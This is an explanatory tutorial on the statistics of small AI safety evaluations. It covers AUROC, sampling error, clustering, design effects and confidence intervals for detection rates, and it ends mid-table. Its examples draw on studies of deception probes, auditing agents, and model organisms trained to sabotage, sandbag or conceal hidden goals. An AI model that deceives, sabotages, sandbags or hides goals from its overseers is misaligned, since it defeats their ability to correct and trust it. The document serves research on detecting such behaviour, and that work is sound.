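# How much small safety evaluations show about detection performance

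## What a detection test measures and why its size matters

A detection test measures how well a detector separates cases that have some unwanted property from cases that lack it. In AI safety, the property might be deception in a chat transcript, a backdoor in a model (a hidden trigger that switches on bad behaviour), or a goal that a model conceals from its users. A *detector* is any procedure that gives a case a score, or a yes or no, on whether it has the property. One type is the activation probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. Another is the monitor, usually a second model that checks the first one's output. A backdoor scanner searches a model for hidden triggers, and an auditing agent is an AI system that prompts a suspect model at length and reports what it found.

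To test a detector, researchers collect cases whose true status they already know. Cases with the property the detector looks for are *positives*, and cases without it are *negatives*. Often there are very few of either, such as two dozen transcripts or five models. A detector that classifies them all correctly may be excellent, or it may be mediocre and lucky. The smaller the test, the harder it is to tell which.

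### Verdicts, rates and thresholds

Take six transcripts, three deceptive and three honest, and a detector that scores each one between 0 and 1. The deceptive transcripts get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The honest ones get 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. To turn scores into verdicts someone has to pick a *threshold*, the score above which the detector flags a transcript. With the threshold at 0.65, the verdicts fall into a two-by-two table:

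| | Flagged | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive (positive) | 2 true positives | 1 false negative |
| Honest (negative) | 1 false positive | 2 true negatives |

The *detection rate*, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of positives that the detector flags, which is 2/3 in this table. The *false-alarm rate*, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of negatives that it flags, which is 1/3. Medical researchers call the detection rate "sensitivity", and they usually report "specificity", which is one minus the false-alarm rate. Each rate has its own denominator, so a test with a thousand honest transcripts and five deceptive ones gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate but a very poor one of the detection rate.

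Lowering the threshold can catch more deceptive transcripts, but it can also raise more false alarms. At 0.75, the detector catches two of the three deceptive transcripts and raises no false alarms. At 0.5, it catches all three but raises one false alarm. A detection rate therefore means little without the false alarm rate, since a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

### Drawing an ROC curve by hand

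The ROC curve (for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from signal detection theory) shows the trade-off between the detection rate, on the vertical axis, and the false-alarm rate, on the horizontal axis, at every threshold. *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) describes how to draw it by hand. The cases are sorted from highest score to lowest, and the curve starts at the bottom left corner. It then follows the list, moving one step up for each positive and one step right for each negative. With three positives and three negatives, each step is a third of the axis long.

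| Score | True status | Step | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | | | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | deceptive | up | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | deceptive | up | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | honest | right | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | deceptive | up | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.4 | honest | right | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.2 | honest | right | 1 | 1 |

The area under this staircase is the AUROC. It consists of three columns, one for each step to the right, each 1/3 wide. Their heights are 2/3, 1 and 1, so the area is 2/9 + 3/9 + 3/9 = 8/9, or about 0.89.

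Counting pairs gives the same result as the curve. Three deceptive and three honest transcripts make nine pairs of one each. The deceptive transcript has the higher score in eight of them, which is 8/9 again. In the ninth, the deceptive transcript scores 0.6 and the honest one 0.7. The two methods agree because each column under the curve stands over one honest transcript, and its height is the share of deceptive transcripts that outscored that transcript. Averaging the heights gives the share of all pairs that the detector ranked correctly. The AUROC is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained this equivalence to radiologists in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, and pointed out that it holds whatever the shape of the two score distributions.

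An AUROC of 1 means that every positive outscored every negative, and random scores would give 0.5 on average. Flach's example has ten positives and ten negatives, which make 100 pairs, and his classifier ranks 80 of them correctly, so its AUROC is 0.80. *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics* (Xia, Broadhurst and colleagues, 2012) also uses ten of each, in a made-up blood-sugar test for disease. One healthy and one diseased patient share a reading of 7.29, so that pair counts as half, and the total is 93.5 out of 100.

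The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector with a high AUROC can still perform badly in use if its operator sets the threshold in the wrong place.

### Sampling error, intervals and power

All the rates so far describe the cases in the test. People want to know the *true* rate, which they would see with an unlimited supply of cases of the same kind. *Sampling error* is the difference between the two rates due to chance in which cases the test included.

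If a detector's true detection rate is 80% and researchers test it on ten deceptive transcripts, it will catch exactly eight in only about 30% of such tests. It will catch seven or fewer in 32% of them and all ten in about 11%. The same detector gets different results because the transcripts differ. The *standard error*, roughly the typical size of the sampling error, is 13 percentage points in this test. With 100 transcripts it would be 4 points, so using ten times as many transcripts makes the error only about three times smaller.

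The number of pairs behind an AUROC overstates the size of the test, because pairs that share a case are not separate observations. Hanley and McNeil's worked example has 58 normal and 51 abnormal brain scans, which make 2,958 pairs. The AUROC is 0.893 and its standard error is 0.032. If the pairs were separate observations, the standard error would be about 0.006. The actual standard error is larger because a single misleading scan can cause errors in dozens of pairs.

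A *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate that allows for sampling error. If many teams ran the same study on fresh cases and each computed a 95% interval by the same procedure, 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. The percentage that actually contain it is the procedure's *coverage*. Some common procedures have coverage well below 95% when the sample is small.

The 95% is how often the procedure produces an interval containing the true value over many repeated studies, not the chance that any one interval contains it. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list common mistakes in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. One is to say that the true value has a 95% chance of lying inside a particular published interval. That claim also requires an assumption about which values were plausible before the study. Another is to expect 95% of future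 estimates to land inside the interval. Even under ideal conditions, with two studies of equal precision, the chance that one study's interval contains the other's estimate is only 83%. Xia and colleagues make this second mistake in an otherwise clear tutorial. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a 2026 review of 55 studies, found such misreadings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

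*Power* is the probability, calculated before a study begins, that the study will detect a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Suppose a study asks an auditor to label ten models as sabotaged or clean, and the auditor has a 70% chance of getting each one right, compared with 50% for guessing. By the usual convention, a score counts as better than guessing only if guessing would do at least as well less than 5% of the time. Guessing gets eight or more right about 5.5% of the time, so the auditor needs at least nine, which this auditor will get only 15% of the time. The study therefore has 15% power and will probably report "no evidence of skill" even though the auditor has some.

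Low power also makes the literature look more contradictory than it is. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if two studies each have 80% power to detect a real effect, there is about one chance in three that only one will detect it. Many small tests have less than 80% power.

### Three questions about one score

People ask a detection score to settle three different things, often without noticing which one they have in mind.

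Whether a detector does better than chance is the least demanding question, and a small test can sometimes answer it. It is also the least interesting question when someone hopes to rely on the detector. Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues (2019), in *Targeted test evaluation*, remark that researchers usually know a medical test beats chance before they start studying its accuracy.

A test of how good a detector is gives an estimate of its detection rate with an interval around it, and the width of the interval matters as much as the estimate. "Better than chance" is compatible with a detection rate of either 60% or 99%.

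Whether a detector is good enough to use depends on what it is for, so the data alone can't settle the question. Korevaar and colleagues want researchers to set minimum acceptable values for both rates before the study, by weighing the consequences of a miss and of a false alarm. The two minimums can be very different. A screening test that misses one patient in a thousand may be well worth having even if it raises a false alarm on 70% of healthy people, since it spares the other 30% further testing. Once the minimums are set, the detector passes only if the whole confidence interval for each rate, not just the estimate, meets the minimum.

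In an example from paediatrics, Cohen and colleagues tested six rules for diagnosing strep throat in children and required at least 85% on both sensitivity and specificity. Five rules fell short. The sixth met the requirement on both estimates, but its confidence intervals extended below 85%, and Cohen and colleagues judged it insufficient. They added that the cause might be too few patients rather than a bad rule. Small studies commonly end this way, with a detector that may well be good enough but too little data to establish it.

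### Probes on transcripts, audits on models

Small tests in AI safety mostly come in two kinds. In the first, researchers run a probe on tens or hundreds of transcripts. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained five deception probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. One of their test sets has 54 transcripts, an honest and a deceptive version of each of 27 scenarios. The assistant's answer is word for word the same in both versions, and only the instructions before it differ. Their best probe on this set reached an AUROC of 0.992. But with 27 honest transcripts, a single false alarm is a rate of 3.7%, so the set is too small to measure how many deceptive transcripts the probe would catch at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and Bajwa and Poesio leave that entry blank.

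Because 54 transcripts were so few, Bajwa and Poesio added a second set of 742, in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. The same probe scored 0.654 on that set. Sampling error does not plausibly explain a drop that large. They suggest that the first set resembles the training data much more closely than the second does. That problem is separate from sample size, and a confidence interval does not account for it.

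In the second kind of study, each case is a whole model. Researchers train a *model organism*, a model with a known unwanted behaviour, and see whether an audit uncovers it. This is expensive, so these studies use very few models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor at Anthropic five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and the human auditor, working from its reports, identified all five models correctly. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Despite the number of transcripts, the auditor made only five judgements. Guessing by coin flip would get all five right one time in 32, so the result is decent evidence that the audit beats guessing, but any estimate of the detection rate is based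 on only three saboteurs.

Larger collections now exist. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) criticised earlier work for offering "only a handful" of models to audit, and released 56 in *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. They ran an auditing agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. The agent named the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. The sample size for each set of tools is 896 runs, 56 models or 14 behaviours, depending on what counts as a case. Because all 56 models have a hidden behaviour, the benchmark gives a detection rate but no false-alarm rate.

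### Ten deceptive transcripts and ten honest ones

A made-up result illustrates most of the problems that such studies raise. Researchers run a detector on ten deceptive transcripts and ten honest ones, and every deceptive transcript scores higher than every honest one. The detector ranks all 100 deceptive-honest pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1.0. Any threshold between the two groups' scores catches all ten deceptive transcripts and flags none of the honest ones. The researchers could truthfully write "100% detection with no false alarms" in their abstract. How bad could the detector be on all the transcripts they did not test and still have produced this result without much luck?

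## Counting the independent cases

How much a result on ten deceptive transcripts shows depends on whether the transcripts are independent. The researchers may have written ten unrelated scenarios, written two and had a language model paraphrase each one five times, or sampled ten answers to a single prompt. The results table would look the same for all three. But a detector that works on one scenario will probably work on its paraphrases too, so a study with two scenarios comes closer to testing two cases than ten.

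The thing that researchers sample separately is the *independent unit*, and the number of such units sets the real sample size.

### What a repeat of the study would draw afresh

The independent unit is whatever would be drawn anew if someone repeated the study. If they would write new scenarios, the unit is the scenario. The unit is the answer if they would only sample new answers to the same scenarios, but the result then holds only for those scenarios. The unit therefore depends on which population the claim is about. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions, and the score as an estimate of the average over all of them. For a detector, the population might be all the deceptive transcripts a model would produce in use, or all models with a hidden goal.

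Paraphrases are the easiest case because someone repeating the study would want new templates, so all the paraphrases of one template count as one unit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that benchmarks of harmful prompts are usually built from a modest number of templates, so they contain less information than the number of prompts suggests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies a strict rule that counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer sampled from any of them as one unit. For one measurement in that paper, counting every row separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

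A subtler confusion arises when a test samples several responses to each prompt, as in a real example from Kaur. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts and reported four on which the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal, or 1.2% of prompts (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The rate per response would be closer to what users experience, but nobody can work it out because the model card gives no count of harmful responses. Dividing four by 1,640 would be a mistake, since the four are prompts and the 1,640 are responses. The card does mention that about half of the sampled responses to one flagged prompt went wrong, so responses to the same prompt are clearly not independent.

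The 54 transcripts in Bajwa and Poesio's smaller test come in pairs, one pair per scenario, and count as 27 units because a repeat of the test would need new scenarios. Pairing makes no difference for the detection rate alone, since each scenario supplies exactly one deceptive transcript. It matters for overall accuracy and the AUROC, which combine both versions of each scenario, because an unusual topic can shift the scores of both. If both scores shift the same way, some of the noise cancels and the AUROC is more precise than with unpaired transcripts. An error estimate has to keep each pair together to account for this.

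In audits, each model usually counts as one independent case. Running an auditing agent sixteen times on one model produces sixteen reports about the same target, and a claim about hidden goals in general requires more models. Prompts within an audit are even less independent than repeated runs. Kaur notes that an expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial must start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first.

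### Why independence matters more than the other assumptions

Statistical tests rely on assumptions, such as normally distributed data or equal variance in every group. Researchers constantly violate these, often with little effect on their results, although heavy-tailed data can make a confidence interval for a correlation unreliable. Violating the assumption of independence is more serious because it can make pure noise look like overwhelming evidence.

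Suppose a probe scores 400 sentences in each of 30 transcripts. In 17 transcripts, all the sentences lean towards "deceptive", and in the other 13 they all lean towards "honest". That split is unremarkable, since a fair coin gives 17 or more heads in 30 tosses 29% of the time. But someone who pools the sentences counts 6,800 leaning towards "deceptive" and 5,200 towards "honest", which is almost fifteen standard errors from an even split and gives a p-value near zero.

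This mistake gets worse as each transcript contributes more sentences. With 4,000 sentences per transcript, the pooled result would look far stronger still, although the number of transcripts would be unchanged. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, calls this error "pseudoreplication", a term from the ecologist Stuart Hurlbert. It is one of the first things to suspect when a p-value is surprisingly small.

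The simplest solution is to average the results within each unit and analyse the averages. In the example, this leaves 30 numbers, and an ordinary test on so few has little statistical power.

### The design effect

Averaging is safe, but it doesn't show how much information the extra cases added. A detector rarely treats paraphrases of one template as identical, so five of them provide more information than one case but less than five independent cases.

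Cases that share a unit form a *cluster*. The *intra-cluster correlation*, written ρ (rho), measures how alike the cases in a cluster are. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients* defines it as ρ = b / (b + w), where b is the variance between clusters and w is the variance within them. It ranges from 0, when cases in the same cluster are no more alike than cases in different clusters, to 1, when every case in a cluster gets the same result and one case per cluster would have been enough.

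With m cases in each cluster, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

This follows from the variance of a cluster's average. Each of the m cases contributes its own variance plus its covariance with each of the m − 1 others in the cluster, which is ρ times that variance. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would give the same precision.

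The ten deceptive transcripts come from two scenarios, with five paraphrases each. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.4 and they count as about seven independent cases. They count as 3.3 if ρ is 0.5 and as two if ρ is 1. Large clusters greatly reduce the effective sample size even when ρ is small. In Kaur's example, with 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, the effective size is only 29% of the number of prompts.

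In education research, where the clusters are groups of students, most values of ρ lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. Language model evaluations can have much higher values. *Who Gets Named* (2026) found a ρ of 0.258 among 20 answers to the same prompt, five from each of four models, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, builds about 45 question variants from each of its rules. Across 30 models, ρ averaged 0.90, which makes the design effect about 40 and the effective sample size about 130. At 75% accuracy, the confidence interval widens from ±1.2 percentage points to ±7.5. Questions built from the same rule are nearly duplicates, and paraphrased safety prompts may well be too.

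### Estimating ρ

The usual estimate, which *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient* sets out, compares the variation between clusters with the variation inside them:

ρ = (B − W) / (B + (m − 1)W)

If a test has five templates with four paraphrases each, and the detector catches 4, 4, 4, 1 and 0 of them, it catches 13 of 20 overall, or 65%. B is the sum of the squared gaps between each template's rate and 65% (0.95), multiplied by the four paraphrases and divided by the number of templates minus one, which gives 0.95. W is the sum of the squared deviations inside each template, divided by the number of transcripts minus the number of templates. Only the template with one catch varies internally, so W is 0.75/15 = 0.05. ρ is 0.90/1.10, or 0.82. The design effect is therefore 3.5, and the 20 transcripts give about as much information as six independent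 ones.

An estimate from five templates is very rough, though. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* warns that estimates of ρ are often very imprecise when there are few clusters. It also says that ρ depends on how common the outcome is when outcomes are yes-or-no, and recommends a separate estimate for each arm of a trial. For a detector, that means one for the positives and another for the negatives. A standard mixed model (a regression that estimates the variation between clusters) can also miss weak clustering. In a simulation in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), the model estimated that variation as exactly zero, even though the data had weak clustering built in.

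When ρ is uncertain, *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends using the number of clusters as the main guide to sample size. This amounts to assuming that ρ is 1, which is pessimistic but avoids having to estimate ρ.

### AuditBench: 896 runs on 14 behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of AuditBench's 14 behaviours into four models and tested each set of tools in 16 runs per model, which gives 64 runs per behaviour and 896 in total. If all 896 runs were independent, the standard error of the 35.5% success rate with ordinary chat access would be √(0.355 × 0.645 / 896), or 1.6 percentage points.

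The runs are not independent. If every run had the same 35.5% chance of success, the agent would find each behaviour in about 23 of its 64 runs, give or take four. But it found one behaviour, withholding information from users who might harm animals, in 60 runs, and another, deferring to users who are wrong, in 17.

A repeat of the study would need new behaviours if its results were meant to apply to hidden behaviours in general, so the cluster is the behaviour and m is 64. With an illustrative ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.3 = 19.9, the effective sample size is about 45, and the standard error is about 7 points.

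The published figures allow a rough check on the 0.3. If the agent had found the other twelve behaviours equally often, ρ would be about 0.11, and it can't be much lower given the two counts above. But Sheshadri and colleagues write that the agent also reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion. If "reliably" means 90% of runs, and the remaining behaviours were about equally hard to find, ρ would be about 0.55.

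| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 896 | 1.6 |
| 0.11 | 7.9 | 113 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 19.9 | 45 | 7.1 |
| 0.55 | 35.7 | 25 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 64 | 14 | 12.8 |

Using a single ρ is a simplification, since two runs on one model probably have more in common than two runs on different models with the same behaviour. The training method matters too. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Sheshadri and colleagues combined two ways of instilling a behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess, so any claim about models trained in other ways extrapolates from only four combinations.

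The text of the paper gives the success rates without confidence intervals and describes no resampling. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times per model "to obtain reliable performance estimates". These repeated runs make the estimate for each model more reliable, but they improve the overall rate of 35.5% much less.

Comparing two sets of tools is easier than estimating one success rate, because both are tested on the same models and a behaviour that is hard to detect lowers both success rates. *Who Gets Named* makes the same point about models that answer the same prompts. But a tool's advantage can vary by behaviour. When the agent could read summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it found the deferential behaviour in 41 runs instead of 17, but the animal-welfare behaviour in 37 instead of 60. A comparison across all fourteen behaviours therefore still rests on only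 fourteen differences.

### One AUROC, two intervals

The same problem affects the AUROC, and one study shows both the narrow interval and the wide one. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) asked whether OpenAI had trained its models on paywalled books. They gave GPT-4o a real paragraph and three paraphrases, and recorded how often it picked the real one. If the model picks correctly more often for books published before its training cutoff than for later ones, it may have seen the earlier books. The earlier books are so treated as the positives and the later ones as the negatives.

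For single paragraphs of paywalled text, the AUROC was 0.64 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.66), based on 8,997 paragraphs. When Rosenblat and colleagues first averaged the scores within each book, the AUROC was 0.82 (interval 0.60 to 0.96), based on 24 books. It is higher for books because averaging the noisy scores of hundreds of paragraphs makes a book easier to classify than any one paragraph.

The paper's appendix has a fairer comparison. For all paragraphs, paywalled and free, the paragraph-level AUROC was about 0.63. Rosenblat and colleagues computed its interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data at random, with replacement, and recording how much the result varies. The interval ran from 0.62 to 0.65 when they resampled paragraphs, and from 0.504 to 0.750, about eight times as wide, when they resampled whole books. The narrow interval shows how much the score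 might change with other paragraphs from the same 24 books. The wide interval is the relevant one for claims about what OpenAI trained on, and its lower end is barely above 0.5, the score expected by chance.

Even 24 overstates the number of independent cases, because only five of the books came out after the cutoff. Rosenblat and colleagues later found that two of those five had been partly available before it as early-release drafts. Removing one of the two raised the book-level AUROC for all paragraphs from 0.79 to 0.86, so a single book can noticeably change the result even when the evaluation includes thousands of paragraphs.

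### Several teams, one model

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a hidden flaw and other groups try to find it. The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). According to a summary by Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams found the hidden objective of a single model.

Three of the four teams uncovered the hidden objective. That is a 75% detection rate with a sample of four if the claim is about how often similar teams would uncover this particular objective. For the claim most readers care about, that audits can find hidden objectives, the sample is one model, however many teams audit it. All four teams might have missed a better-hidden objective or found an easier one.

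Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used more models, ten in all. A team of auditors received five in each of two games and had to work out which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test of ability. To win a game, the team had to assign at least 90% credence to every sandbagger and no more than 50% to any benign model, and back each accusation with evidence that a referee scored at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. The rule is sensible for a contest, but it reduces five models to a single win or loss. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of auditors are too few to estimate detection rates.

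### When more runs per model do help

Extra runs can add information. A cluster of m runs is equivalent to m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent cases, where ρ is the correlation between runs in the cluster. This number never exceeds 1/ρ.

| ρ | Worth of 4 runs | Worth of 16 runs | Worth of unlimited runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

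So more runs help when results vary a lot from run to run and little from model to model. Miller makes the same argument by splitting the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions in the benchmark and one from randomness in the answers. Only the second part shrinks when the model answers each question again. In his example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third. Answering four times cuts it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

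Applied to AuditBench with a ρ of 0.3, doubling the runs would raise the effective sample size from 45.0 to 45.8. Doubling the behaviours, with the same number of runs on each, would raise it to 90. (Planning a study around this trade-off is a matter for later.)

More runs also help when the claim is about one model. One AuditBench model had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat access and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into more interpretable features. A single run with each tool could easily have given the same result for both. Sixteen runs with each are decent evidence that the autoencoder helps on that model, although Sheshadri and colleagues chose the case as an illustration from many combinations.

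### Too few clusters for clustered standard errors

Researchers who know their data are clustered often use *clustered standard errors*, which don't require a separate estimate of ρ. The procedure adds up the cases' deviations from the overall average within each cluster, squares these totals, sums the squares, divides by n² and takes the square root. If cases in the same cluster tend to deviate in the same direction, their deviations don't cancel and the standard error grows. Miller computed clustered standard errors for three question-answering benchmarks. The result was 3.05 times the naive standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H.

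DROP has 588 passages, but with only a handful of clusters the method underestimates the standard error, making results look more precise than they are. It measures deviations from the sample's own average, which the clusters have pulled towards them, so the deviations come out too small. With only one cluster, they cancel and the standard error is practically zero. The formula would therefore give almost no uncertainty for an audit success rate from a single model, regardless of the number of runs.

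When there are only a few clusters, the standard error may also be well off. With 14 behaviours, it is estimated from just 14 numbers, and the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side doesn't allow for that uncertainty. Cameron and Miller (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference* (Douglas Miller, not the author of the benchmark paper), call this the "few clusters" problem: tests find effects too often and intervals miss the true value too often. *GYROval* cites a customary minimum of about 50 clusters, and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. MacKinnon (2025), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, doubts that any fixed minimum is safe, because other features of the data can matter a great deal.

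A partial fix is to average within clusters and use the t distribution, which has a larger multiplier for small samples. For 14 behaviours the multiplier is 2.16. With a ρ of 0.3, AuditBench's 35.5% would then have an interval from about 20% to 51%. Treating the runs as independent would give 32% to 39%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, prefer a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate. In their simulations of small clustered benchmarks, it was the only method whose intervals had the right coverage at every sample size. Coverage was too low with clustered standard errors. They generated the data from the same model the Bayesian method assumes, which gives it an advantage. When they varied that assumption, its coverage was still generally at least as high as that of the standard methods.

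Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into an exact interval formula for a detection rate, because those formulas require a whole number of independent trials and an effective sample size is usually fractional. Clustered standard errors don't help with the ten deceptive transcripts either. The detector caught all ten, so every deviation is zero and the standard error is also zero, whether the transcripts came from ten scenarios or from two.

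## Putting an interval on a detection rate or a false-alarm rate

When a detector gets every case right, as often happens in small safety tests, the standard error is zero even if the cases are independent. The interval taught in most introductory statistics courses then has zero width. Several better intervals exist, and for a perfect count they take one line of arithmetic.

### How the textbook interval fails

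The textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

Here p̂ is the observed rate and n is the number of independent cases. This formula, called the Wald interval, uses a normal curve to approximate the binomial distribution, which gives the actual probability of each possible count.

If a detector catches ten deceptive transcripts out of ten, p̂ is 1, the square root is 0, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. If it flags none of ten honest transcripts, the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The formula also fails at nine out of ten, where the interval runs from 71% to an impossible 109%.

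The interval is least reliable for the best detectors. A detector with a true detection rate of 98% will catch all ten transcripts in 82% of such tests. In each of those tests, the interval is a single point at 100%, which excludes the true rate. The supposed 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only 18% of the time.

More cases improve the coverage, but not reliably. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage for many sample sizes and found that it rises and falls erratically as the sample grows. For a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the coverage is 94.5% with 591 honest transcripts but 79.2% with 592. A test with exactly one false alarm gives an interval that just reaches 0.5% with 591 transcripts and falls just short with 592. About 15% of tests have exactly one false alarm, so the coverage drops by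 about 15 points.

Textbooks usually say that the interval is safe to use if the expected numbers of successes and failures are both at least 5, or at least 10. Brown and colleagues found this rule unreliable too. At a true rate of 50%, the interval's coverage is 95.1% with 17 cases but only 91.9% with 40, even though both expected numbers are 20 in the larger sample.

### The exact interval

The Clopper-Pearson interval works directly with the binomial distribution, which is why people also call it the "exact" interval, as *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) explains. It contains every true rate that the observed count doesn't rule out. If the detector caught x of n cases, the two limits are:

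- lower limit: the true rate at which catching x or more would have a probability of 2.5%
- upper limit: the true rate at which catching x or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%

Software has to solve these equations for most counts, but a perfect count is easy. A detector with a true detection rate of p catches all n cases with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to 0.025 gives

lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

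and the upper limit is 100%. For ten out of ten, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/10), or 69.2%. A detector with that true rate would have a one in forty chance of catching all ten.

The same method gives an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. If there are no false alarms in n trials, the limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 30.8% for ten trials.

The two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Someone who only wants to claim that the detection rate is at least some value can put the full 5% on one side, which changes the lower limit to 0.05^(1/n), or 74.1% for ten out of ten. They have to choose before the test. If they use the one-sided limit when the count turns out perfect and the two-sided interval otherwise, coverage can fall to about 93% with ten cases.

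### The rule of three

If a detector raises no false alarms on n honest transcripts, the one-sided upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. The exact limit p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. With no false alarms on 300 transcripts, the true false-alarm rate is probably below 1%.

*Missing data as data* credits this rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Drug companies use it for side effects that none of their trial patients had. There it can make a rare side effect look more common than it is, because people read the upper limit as an estimate. If a detector raises no false alarms in 30 honest transcripts, 10% is likewise an upper limit on its false-alarm rate, not an estimate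 of it.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three only for samples above 30. With ten cases, the rule gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact one-sided limit is 25.9%. With three cases, it gives 100%. The numerator of 3 is for a one-sided 95% limit. It becomes 3.7 for a two-sided 95% interval and 4.6 for a one-sided 99% limit. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* prefers a general formula because it lets researchers choose the confidence level.

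### Wilson and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval keeps the normal curve but fixes the standard error. The Wald formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which is why it vanishes at 100%. Wilson's method instead asks of each possible true rate p whether the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that p itself would produce, √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for p gives the two limits:

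(x + 1.92 ± 1.96 √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

For a perfect count this simplifies to n/(n + 3.84), so the lower limit for ten out of ten is 10/13.84, or 72.2%.

A Bayesian interval starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing which true rates were plausible before the test, and updates it with the data. The simplest prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After x catches and n − x misses, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1, and the interval is its middle 95%. When there are no misses, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/(n + 1)), which is 71.5% for ten out of ten.

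Unlike a confidence interval, a Bayesian credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate if the prior is right. But using a uniform prior means assuming that a new detector has a 50% chance of catching fewer than half of all cases. An interval that covers the middle 95% of the distribution also leaves out the top 2.5%, even when the detector catches every case. For ten out of ten, it ends at 99.8% and so excludes a perfect detector.

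Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, noticed that the lower limit of the exact interval equals the lower limit of this Bayesian interval with one success removed from the data. For example, the exact lower limit for ten out of ten is the Bayesian lower limit for nine out of nine.

The four methods compare as follows for a test with ten deceptive transcripts:

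| Caught | Wald | Exact | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 of 10 | 55.2% to 104.8% | 44.4% to 97.5% | 49.0% to 94.3% | 48.2% to 94.0% |
| 9 of 10 | 71.4% to 108.6% | 55.5% to 99.7% | 59.6% to 98.2% | 58.7% to 97.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 69.2% to 100% | 72.2% to 100% | 71.5% to 99.8% |

### What a perfect count establishes

The lower limit on the detection rate after a perfect count depends only on the number of cases:

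| Perfect count | Exact, two-sided | Exact, one-sided | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
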